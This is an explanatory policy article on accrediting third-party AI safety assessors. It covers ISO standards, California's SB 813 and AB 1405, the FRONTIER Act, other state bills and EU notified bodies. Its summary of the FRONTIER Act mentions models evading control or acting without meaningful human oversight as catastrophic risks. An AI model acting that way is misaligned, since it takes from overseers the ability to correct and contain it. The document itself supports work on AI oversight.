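# Accrediting third-party AI safety assessors: voluntary schemes, three-year terms and the record of other industries

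## What does it mean to accredit an AI safety assessor?

An AI safety assessor is an outside organisation that audits, tests or verifies an AI developer's models or safety practices. Assessors include the research groups METR and Apollo Research, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and accounting firms or security consultancies when they take on such work. Accreditation is a formal finding by an accreditor that an assessor is competent and independent enough to do a stated kind of assessment. The accreditor is either a government agency or a body that acts with a government's backing.

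Accreditors have long approved medical laboratories and the firms that certify companies' quality systems, but the practice is new in AI safety. Outside assessors of AI developers mostly work from public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a developer does give assessors access to its files, it does so under a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Governments have begun to approve assessors, as California will under SB 813, a September 2026 law.

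### The chain of roles

A certificate that IBM obtained for its work on Granite, its family of openly released language models, shows the roles in order.

The chain begins with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in 2023 by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and its sister body the IEC. It lists requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organisation governs its AI work. In 2024 the accreditor ANAB, the accreditation board of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), approved the audit firm Schellman to certify organisations against that standard. Schellman then audited IBM. According to IBM, the audit looked at governance policies, data practices and technical safeguards. A company that wants to build a product on IBM's Granite models has seen none of IBM's records and relies on the certificate.

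ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, a guide to the rules for certifiers, calls this sequence a "chain of trust". Trust can fail at any point in the chain, including the start. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a business to adopt a responsible-AI policy, set objectives such as fairness, assess impacts and log how its systems behave. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic argue in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that this leaves the hard part to the company under audit, which chooses the policy and objectives against which all of this is judged. In January 2025, Anthropic announced an accredited certificate under the same standard (Anthropic, 2025). Such a certificate is decent evidence that a risk process exists and that people follow it, but it contains no finding about how a model will respond to a request for help with a pathogen.

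### Why anyone wants an accreditor

The company at the end of IBM's chain cannot see what happens inside the developer. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe an information gap between the staff who carry out a developer's safety policy and almost everyone else, including the developer's own board. Publishing more would narrow the gap but not close it because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. An assessor can examine those details inside the developer and report the findings.

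Outsiders cannot check the quality of an assessor's report, because they saw neither the evidence nor the work. They also cannot judge it by later results, as buyers can with most purchases, because the harms of greatest concern are rare. A model that passed a careless assessment may run for years without a disaster, while one that passed a careful assessment may still do damage. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. A lenient assessor can undercut a thorough one on price, because their certificates look the same to outsiders.

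An accreditor can inspect an assessor's staff, methods and files on the buyer's behalf. ISO (2017) similarly says in the introduction to ISO/IEC 17011, its standard for accreditors, that people who depend on assessments need to know the assessors are competent and so want an impartial body to attest to it.

Someone must also vouch for the accreditor, and in the ISO system accreditors evaluate one another. A more serious limit is that the accreditor's evidence is indirect. The public wants to know whether an assessor would catch a dangerous model, but under ISO/IEC 17011 the accreditor judges competence by the assessor's conformity with the accreditation requirements. Conformity is a reasonable proxy where test methods have a long record, but in AI the methods themselves are in doubt. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes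 it as "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. An assessor may follow its protocol exactly and still measure the wrong thing, and an accreditor that checks only whether the protocol was followed will not notice.

### Accreditation, certification, registration and licensing

ISO defines accreditation as an outside body's attestation that an assessor has shown its competence in "specific conformity assessment tasks". Conformity assessment means checking something against stated requirements. Every accreditation has a scope, which the accreditor must state. A certifier's scope lists the standards it may certify against, and a laboratory's scope lists the properties it tests and the tests it performs. A firm's accreditation therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know its scope. Schellman's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001,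 for example, covers audits of management systems and is not evidence that the firm could determine whether a model will help a novice make a toxin.

Certification goes to the party being assessed. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a working group that included Hadfield defined it as an independent body's attestation that an organisation, its personnel, its systems or its products meet specified standards, typically accompanied by a mark or label. A certificate means that an assessor found the requirements met. It doesn't establish that the requirements were demanding, or that the assessor was competent, because an unaccredited certifier can also issue certificates.

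Registration publicly lists a person or organization as an assessor, and may also bind them to rules of conduct. California's AB 1405, signed together with SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Registration need not include a test of skill, and California has a separate designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise in judging AI risks.

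Licensing adds legal permission to the finding. Without a licence, an assessor either may not sell the service or may sell it, but the work does not count legally. A licence shows that the assessor met the government's minimum standard, but not by how much the assessor exceeded it.

Actual schemes use these words loosely, so with any new scheme it helps to check who or what is being approved before considering what the approval is called. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the British communications regulator, covers two uses of "accreditation", one for checks on products and their providers and the other for checks on the organisations that do the checking. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, accreditation is given to a piece of technology, software that detects illegal content.

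### What the assessor examines

Suppose a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) promises to test how much each new model could help someone make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that crosses a set threshold. Developers make such promises in safety frameworks, which set out how they will keep severe risks acceptable. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. An assessor could examine three things in this case.

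A reviewer could check compliance, meaning whether the developer ran the tests it promised and held back the model when the results called for that. Homewood and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The reviewer can work from the developer's framework as written, break it into a list of controls and check each one, or rate how mature the underlying processes are. Anthropic and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, had both committed to commissioning such reviews.

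An assessor could judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, meaning that it draws the line in the right place and promises measures that are enough for the risk. A developer whose framework permits nearly everything will easily pass a compliance review, so a favourable compliance report means little if the framework is lax.

An assessor could instead test the model itself. In red-teaming, for instance, testers attack a model with prompts meant to draw out harmful behaviour and record which ones succeed. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. Still, a test result applies to one version of a model under the conditions of the test. Brundage and colleagues warn against treating it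 as a judgement of the company, since danger can also come from poor security, weak internal decision-making, or models that a developer uses only in-house.

These jobs call for different people. For a minimal compliance review Homewood and colleagues suggest one of the Big Four accounting firms; for a more ambitious one they would add a specialist in model evaluation. The international standards on conformity assessment divide the work in a comparable way:

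| Standard | Whom it governs | Nearest AI case |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditors | ANAB, when it approves Schellman |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Schellman, when it audits IBM |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | An organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A body that certifies a particular AI system |

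The AI-specific standards that add to this are few and recent. ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, dates from July 2025 (ISO, 2025), half a year after Anthropic announced its certificate. Accrediting testing laboratories is difficult because the accreditor must name the tests in the scope, and tests of AI models change constantly. ISO/IEC 17011 does allow a "flexible scope", under which an assessor may change its methods within the competence that the accreditor has confirmed.

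Compliance reviews are most like management-system audits, and model tests are most like laboratory work. Assessments of adequacy have no obvious place in the table, because conformity assessment only checks whether something meets a requirement. It has no procedure for deciding whether the requirement is strict enough, so someone else has to decide that.

### Two clocks

Approvals expire, and in this system the assessor's approval and the developer's certificate expire separately.

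ISO/IEC 17011 limits an accreditation cycle to five years. The accreditor must assess a sample of the assessor's scope at least every two years and fully reassess the assessor before the cycle ends. It may also make extraordinary visits after complaints or changes.

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management system certificate normally runs on a three-year cycle. IAS (2021), an American accreditor, describes the cycle as an initial audit in two stages, a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, and a recertification audit in the third year, before the certificate expires. Some certifiers began issuing one-year certificates, partly to make sure clients paid for the next audit. European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) states that these certificates must still show the three-year cycle.

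An assessor's accreditation and the certificates it issues can expire at different times. Suppose an accreditor approves an assessor in January 2027 for five years. If the assessor certifies a developer in January 2030 for three years, the certificate runs to January 2033, a year after the assessor's accreditation ends. Anyone who relies on that certificate in 2032 needs to know whether the accreditor renewed its approval. It also matters which of these periods a proposal sets. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the successive texts of SB 813. In the first version, the "three years" was the term of the assessor's approval, not the life of a developer's certificate.

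Neither schedule matches the pace at which models change. Brundage and colleagues observe that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust a model or the software around it. They propose that each finding come with conditions of validity and lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

### From regulatory markets to independent verification organisations

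In IBM's chain, a committee of ISO and the IEC decided whether the requirements were strict enough. Hadfield and Clark think this is the wrong approach for AI. Industry experts, most of them employees of the companies that will adopt the standards, can reasonably settle how to stop boilers exploding, because everyone agrees on that goal. But what counts as unfair discrimination by an algorithm, or as an acceptable risk to the public, is a political choice, and leaving it to private committees creates what they call a democratic deficit. Governments have the legitimacy to make that choice but suffer from a technical deficit, meaning they cannot turn legal aims into technical requirements fast enough.

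*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), drafted in December 2019, proposes that government set the outcomes that regulation must achieve, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. Government would then license private regulators that can show their methods achieve those outcomes. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator by law, but could choose which one and switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. They are not supposed to compete on strictness, because government would hold them all to the same outcomes and could suspend or revoke the licence of any that fell short.

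All this depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes. It can count road accidents, but not the biological attacks that a model might one day make easier. For that case, Hadfield and Clark give the licensing decision to a group of experts, who would ask whether a red-teaming company's work warrants "high confidence" that non-state actors could not get significant help from the model. The group would refine its criteria as it learned. That is sensible enough, but expert judgement of an assessor's competence is close to ordinary accreditation, so the promised shift from judging methods to measuring results has yet to happen for catastrophic risks.

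Fathom, an American nonprofit with philanthropic funding, turned the idea into a legislative model. Its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* appeared during a fight in Congress over a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Under the model, a state or federal government sets safety goals and authorises independent verification organisations (IVOs) to develop technical criteria and certify the developers that meet them. Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified consumer products in the twentieth century, as a precedent. It also draws openly on regulatory markets, as shown by Hadfield's keynote at its workshop on IVOs in Paris in February 2026.

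Unlike Schellman, an IVO both writes the technical criteria and applies them, so whoever accredits it must judge whether the criteria are sound as well as whether the IVO can apply them. Private regulators in Hadfield and Clark's scheme have the same double role. Hadfield and Clark would require developers by law to use these regulators, whereas developers would volunteer under Fathom's model, attracted by a seal of approval and perhaps by some protection from lawsuits. Demand has been slow to develop. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, panellists at the Paris workshop thought that industry demand for independent assurance was still too weak, and that venture capitalists were hesitant to invest in a market that had not shown it could grow.

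## Which governments have set up or proposed schemes for approving AI assessors?

By early December 2026, the European Union and California had enacted schemes for approving AI assessors, and several proposals were before Congress. California's scheme is not yet operating, and its agency has until 2028 to write the rules. None of the federal bills has become law. Illinois requires large developers to undergo audits but appears not to have made anyone responsible for approving the auditors.

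| Scheme | Who approves assessors | Must developers undergo assessment? | What assessors examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency, by designation | No | Risks of any AI system or model | Signed 9 September 2026; rules due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration | No | Controls needed to comply with state law | Signed 9 September 2026; registry due by 1 January 2029 |
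| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently nobody | Yes, every year | Major frontier developers | Signed July 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Undecided | No | Models and applications, for risks of injury and property damage | Study ordered; report due 1 November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, by licence | Yes, for the largest | Adequacy of controls on catastrophic risk | Introduced 23 July 2026; revision announced 19 November |
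| EU AI Act | An authority in each member state | For some high-risk systems | Conformity with the Act | Law since 2024; delay to high-risk duties under negotiation in April 2026 |

### California's two laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the same day. Both assign work to the state's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology.

Under SB 813, the agency designates IVOs. By 1 January 2028 it must decide what applicants have to submit, publish criteria for judging them and settle how it would suspend or end a designation. The law sets no deadline for designating any IVOs. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so the agency will be judging methods as well as credentials. It must convene advisory working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to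 the Legislature.

An IVO is an auditor with "demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model". The law sets no threshold of computing power or revenue, and it defines AI broadly enough to include both a hospital's triage software and a frontier model. Expertise in assessing one is little evidence of expertise in assessing the other, so the usefulness of a designation will depend largely on whether the agency states its scope, as ISO accreditors do.

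Nobody has to use an IVO. SB 813 expressly does not make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements". Firms without the designation can still sell the same risk assessment, so the scheme accredits assessors without requiring them to hold a licence. The agency must also publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

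Earlier versions of the bill went further. Fathom backed it as part of a campaign for similar laws in other states. Under the campaign's proposal, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes it, companies that prove they adhere to safety standards would get some legal immunity. The first version of the bill had the state's Attorney General designate the assessors, and a later one gave the task to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission. The enacted law drops both the commission and the immunity. It keeps only a rule that an audit done to an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. The Senate approved the final amendments 37 to 0, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026).

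AB 1405 covers a narrower kind of work and is much stricter about who may do it. From 1 January 2029, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California. Registered auditors must give the agency specified information, pay an annual fee, follow independence rules and display their registration number in advertisements. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises the successive drafts, which moved the starting date from January 2027 to January 2029. Accountants and accounting firms licensed in California are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, because the state's Board of Accountancy already regulates them. A Big Four firm and a small model-testing group could therefore do the same audit under different regulators.

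The two bills were separate until June 2026, when their authors, Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, announced that they would amend them to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs in order to comply with state law. Suppose a developer invites a research group to test whether a new model would help someone make a pathogen. If no state law requires the test, the group is probably not conducting a covered audit and can continue without registering.

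If the developer also asks the same group to check whether the developer has followed its published safety framework, this second job looks like a covered audit, and from 2029 the group would have to register before offering it. An earlier California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with such a framework.

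Registration appears to involve no test of skill, so a firm could lawfully sell compliance audits in 2029 without any official having considered whether it is competent. A client who cares about competence would also have to look for the voluntary IVO designation. Leaving competence to a voluntary scheme is defensible, because a compulsory skills test might keep out good assessors while the field's methods are unsettled. But a buyer could easily assume that the state has found a registered firm competent.

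### Illinois, Virginia and other states

In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which StateScoop reports requires major frontier developers to undergo annual independent third-party audits. The act creates demand for auditors but appears not to set up a body to accredit them. If so, developers will choose their own auditors, and the public will have to take the auditors' competence on trust.

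A developer that must buy an audit but gains nothing from a thorough one has a reason to hire the cheapest firm that satisfies the Illinois statute. California's law, by contrast, offers a way to identify competent assessors but does not require developers to hire them. The two laws could complement each other if developers subject to the Illinois mandate chose California-designated IVOs. In any case, California's agency must, where practicable, accept audit reports that developers commissioned to meet substantially similar requirements elsewhere, which would spare them some duplicate work.

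The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, a legislative study body, to evaluate a framework for IVOs, which would assess whether AI models and applications follow best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist, how well developers' precautions can be judged with current methods, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If it favours a framework, it must then examine whether the state could license IVOs and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency or another agency could run the scheme. The law does not approve any assessors or place any requirements on developers. It set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the commission's report.

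That order of questions is sensible, because an agency can't meaningfully license people to measure a risk until it has some idea of how to recognise a good measurement. Discouragingly, the Center for Democracy and Technology finds little agreement about which AI risks matter most or how they might arise, and notes that it is hard to predict how people will use a system.

Fathom's campaign has also reached Connecticut, where there is a proposal to pilot assessors of this kind, and Ohio, where there is a similar bill, HB 628.

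### Federal licences under the FRONTIER Act

Congress has considered a more demanding version in a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, would license and oversee IVOs. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes this plan and the proposed duties for developers to publish risk frameworks and report safety incidents.

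The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, gives the licensing power to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The bill sorts developers into tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

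| Tier | Threshold | Required outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | None |
| Large frontier developer | Also, over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Yearly compliance audit by an unlicensed third party |
| Very large frontier developer | Also, over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

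The first kind of assessment checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor needs no licence, but must have "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier-model safety. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, it must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

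The licensed IVO has the harder task of judging whether the framework, the company's governance and its precautions are adequate, and as the previous section explained, ordinary conformity assessment has no procedure for that. Under the test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), mitigation is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious act without meaningful human oversight (a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it), or evading control. Risks from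 a company's internal use of its models also count.

Government would set the principle and private assessors would apply it, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed, but the principle leaves a lot to the assessors' judgement. For example, a model might speed up drug discovery but also have some small chance of helping a terrorist. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the danger, because nobody has a reliable probability for the attack or an agreed value for the drugs. The Under Secretary would reduce the room for disagreement by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and by reviewing each applicant's proposed methods before licensing it. Even so, an IVO would be making part of a political choice in what is called a technical assessment.

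Coverage also has gaps. Because a developer must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, a laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $3 billion over three years would need no IVO. One that had spent $5 billion and earned $40 million would also be exempt from the compliance audit, although it would still have to publish reports on new models and report safety incidents. How dangerous a model is doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation but could not lower them, so if more efficient training methods produced dangerous capabilities with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to act again.

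The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The obligation on very large developers would begin a year after the first licence went to an IVO with room for a client. If the rules took the full 180 days, that could be about a year and a half after enactment, plus however long the first application took. If no qualified applicant came forward, the obligation would never begin. The bill makes entry easier for small specialists by letting an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment. A group that only tests models for biological risk could work under a larger firm's licence, provided it met the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

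Under the bill, unlike California's scheme, an IVO's findings could also have legal consequences for a model. An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the developer could challenge the order at an expedited hearing and in court.

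Fathom welcomed the bill. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its co-founder Andrew Freedman said that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place would not work, and called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. The FRONTIER Act would create that market but, unlike Fathom's own model, would require the biggest customers to buy verification.

### What the November revision changed

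The July bill would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan said it targeted laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill would probably have blocked Illinois's annual audits. SB 813 seems less likely to have been blocked, because it places no obligation on developers.

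On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The clearest change is that the revised version does not override stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They regard this as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The bill would still have a new regulator in the Commerce Department establish an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

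For assessors, the change means that a federal scheme would be added to the state ones. A very large developer might face an annual audit under Illinois law as well as whatever federal evaluation the final text requires. Some duplication seems acceptable if it keeps Illinois's mandate in place while Congress deliberates, particularly given how slowly Congress has moved. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. That month, the last action LegiScan listed for the July bill was its referral to two committees on the day it was introduced. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

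### MONITOR, SAFE AI and Anthropic's draft

Two rival proposals appeared around the start of December. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both would set up a Commerce Department regulator, an evaluation regime and a power to block models. Both would also leave stronger state laws in place. They differ over how much the government would do itself.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime. The approval would apply to the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act as introduced would license the assessor. Under MONITOR, an assessor's report could at most be evidence for a decision that officials make. Officials could therefore still catch a careless assessor's mistakes before a model is released, but the government would need enough expertise to review each release.

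The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy (a Republican), would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract, which removes one of the main reasons for accrediting assessors. The plan would also face what Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit, because the government would have to compete with developers to hire evaluators. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow and would make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

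Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, and *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

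Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already is. The two bills differ less on assessors than that verdict suggests. The July FRONTIER bill, like the draft, let unlicensed third parties do the yearly compliance audits. They differ on the largest developers, for whom the FRONTIER bill required an assessor, vetted beforehand by the government, to judge adequacy. Under the draft, the government would also have no licence to revoke, so an evaluator that did poor work could keep working as long as developers would hire it.

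### The White House deadline

Developers may have to hire outside auditors well before any of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026 that, following a White House accord of 29 September, a White House body called the SI Force had set 31 December as the deadline for frontier developers to engage external safety auditors. They also describe MONITOR's approval requirement as in effect a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach to new models.

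None of the American approval schemes can be ready by then. California has not had to publish its criteria, and no federal IVO licence exists. Unless the White House vets the auditors itself, developers will pick them from a market where the available accreditations, such as Schellman's, cover management systems rather than model testing. The firms hired first will gain experience and access that later applicants lack, and they will already be established by the time accreditation rules are written.

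### Notified bodies in the European Union

The European scheme, set out in the AI Act, is based on a system that the EU has long used for products such as medical devices and lifts. Each member state names a notifying authority, which assesses applicants, designates those that qualify as notified bodies and monitors them. A state may have its national accreditation body do the assessing and monitoring. A notified body can serve clients across the EU.

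The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives outside assessors, known as notified bodies, a limited role. Providers of most listed high-risk systems, including software for screening job applicants or scoring borrowers, check their own systems' compliance. Biometric systems are the main exception. A company selling software that identifies people by their faces must use a notified body if official European technical standards don't exist or it hasn't applied them in full. If it has applied them in full, it may choose to check itself. AI that forms a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through the assessment required by existing product law, which involves a notified body only where that law calls for one.

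The Act regulates frontier models separately, as general-purpose AI models, and gives their supervision to the European Commission, whose AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Notified bodies do not certify these models, so a European developer could hold a certificate for a face-recognition product and legally have none for the far more capable model behind its chatbot.

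The parts of the Act also take effect at different times. The rules on notified bodies and the duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025. The duties for listed high-risk systems were to follow a year later, but The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter, reported that in April 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were broadly aligned on a delay. Their amendments, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would move the date to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Member states would then have had 28 months from August 2025 to designate notified bodies before the first high-risk duties took effect.

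## How would a government body approve, supervise and remove an assessor?

None of the American laws and bills contains a complete procedure for approving assessors. SB 813 leaves California's Government Operations Agency to write one by 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would leave the same job to a federal official. The agency and the official could both borrow from ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, which covers every step from application to withdrawal of accreditation. The agency has a reason to do so, because under SB 813 it must align its procedures with existing audit and assurance standards where practicable.

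Suppose a twenty-person firm tests whether AI models would help a novice make a biological weapon, and it wants official approval for that work.

### From application to decision

Under ISO/IEC 17011, the firm applies for a defined scope and states the limits of what it can do. It cannot apply to be an "AI safety assessor" in general. It must sign a legally enforceable agreement with the accreditor, open its staff, premises and records to the accreditor, and arrange for the accreditor to watch it at work. Where applicable, its contracts with clients must also give the accreditor access. That could be awkward in AI, since a developer that had reluctantly shown an unreleased model to twenty outsiders would have to admit the accreditor's observers as well.

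SB 813 requires less at this stage. An applicant submits its proposed benchmarks and methods, its qualifications, information that addresses the agency's criteria, and documents that let the agency verify the rest. The law doesn't mention a scope or access to clients' premises.

The accreditor must then check that it has competent people available for the assessment and can do it in reasonable time, and it must tell the applicant if it can't. It appoints a team leader and, where needed, other assessors and technical experts. Technical experts need no training as assessors, but they work under someone who has it. The applicant sees the names in advance and may object to any of them. Objections seem likely in such a small field, where an expert on biological testing may well have worked for a rival firm or a developer.

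The team reads the firm's documents first, and the accreditor can end the process there. If the documents are good enough, the team tests the firm's competence on a sample of work that represents the whole scope. It can interview staff, read old case files or arrive unannounced. It can also watch the firm carry out an assessment, which is called witnessing, and the accreditor must give a reason if it decides that witnessing is inappropriate. For certifiers of management systems, the International Accreditation Forum's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) sets further mandatory rules on witnessing.

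SB 813 doesn't require anyone to watch an applicant at work. An agency that relied on written applications would learn how well a firm describes its tests, but not how well it runs them. California's agency can and should require someone to watch applicants run tests when it writes its rules.

ISO also lists proficiency testing among the techniques, in which an accreditor looks at how a laboratory performed in comparisons with other laboratories. For AI, the accreditor might give several applicants the same model, in which the developer had hidden a dangerous ability, and record who found it. That would be much more direct evidence of competence than any review of documents. The test would need a cooperative developer, and each round would need a new model because the answer would soon become known.

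At the end of the visit, the team reports its findings and lists in writing any requirement that the firm failed to meet. The firm must explain the cause of each failure and correct it by a deadline. The team may point out areas for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions, because the accreditor would then be judging its own advice on the next visit.

Competent people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit the firm, and the accreditor may not outsource that decision. The accreditor then publishes the firm's name, its scope and the date the accreditation took effect. ANAB (2022), the American accreditor that approved Schellman, can grant a shorter term with increased monitoring, which would suit a young testing firm whose methods look sound but have little track record.

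### Surveillance, renewal and loss of approval

Between the regular checks, the firm must tell its accreditor without delay about significant changes in its ownership, key staff or resources. This matters a great deal for a small specialist firm, which could still hold its certificate after losing most of its competence in a week because its two biologists left for a developer.

SB 813 relies on an annual report to supervise an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO submits its first report no sooner than 12 months after designation. Each report goes to the agency and the Legislature, summarises the IVO's standards and methods, and describes changes in its application information, governance and funding. Unless the agency's rules require more, the agency might learn of a change in staff, such as the IVO's biologists, a year late. SB 813 does not provide for visits to the IVO.

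To renew an accreditation under ISO/IEC 17011, the accreditor reassesses the body against every requirement of the relevant standard and makes a new decision. SB 813 sets no term and so has no renewal. The agency must regularly review its criteria and revise them as technology and practice change, but the law doesn't require it to recheck the IVOs it has already designated. ISO, by contrast, requires an accreditor that changes its requirements to verify that each accredited body meets the new ones. The omission is serious for AI, where an IVO designated in 2028 could still hold its designation in 2032 based on methods that the agency no longer accepts from new applicants. The agency could require rechecks in its own procedures.

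An accreditor that finds a problem can suspend all or part of a firm's scope for a time, permanently cancel the part that the firm can no longer do well, or withdraw the whole accreditation. It must start the withdrawal process if there is evidence of fraud or the firm has deliberately concealed information. The firm can appeal, and people who were not involved in the disputed decision must make or approve the ruling. ANAB limits appeals to whether it followed its procedures. This protects a firm from arbitrary treatment but gives it no second opinion on a technical judgement, which might be what it needs most in a field where experts disagree about methods.

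### California's criteria and Virginia's plan

SB 813 lists four things that the agency must consider, at a minimum, when it decides who qualifies as an IVO:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment;
- whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise;
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest, including financial ones (it may take a client's money, but not on terms that depend on the result);
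- whether it is independent of the party it assesses, in management and operations as well as in its conclusions.

These criteria cover a firm's competence and honesty, not how safe an AI system should be. The law applies them to a system or model "in operation", which leaves some doubt about whether the agency should also judge an applicant's skill at testing models before release.

Virginia's legislators considered licensing IVOs before they settled for a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), as introduced in January, would have required anyone who wanted to act as an IVO in the state to get a licence from the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA). Each applicant would have had to submit a plan naming the risks it intended to verify. For each risk, the plan had to define an acceptable level, propose measurable metrics, set target levels with the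 data behind them, and describe how the IVO would check that verified systems kept meeting the targets. It also had to say what developers must do to reduce the risk and when the IVO would revoke its verification.

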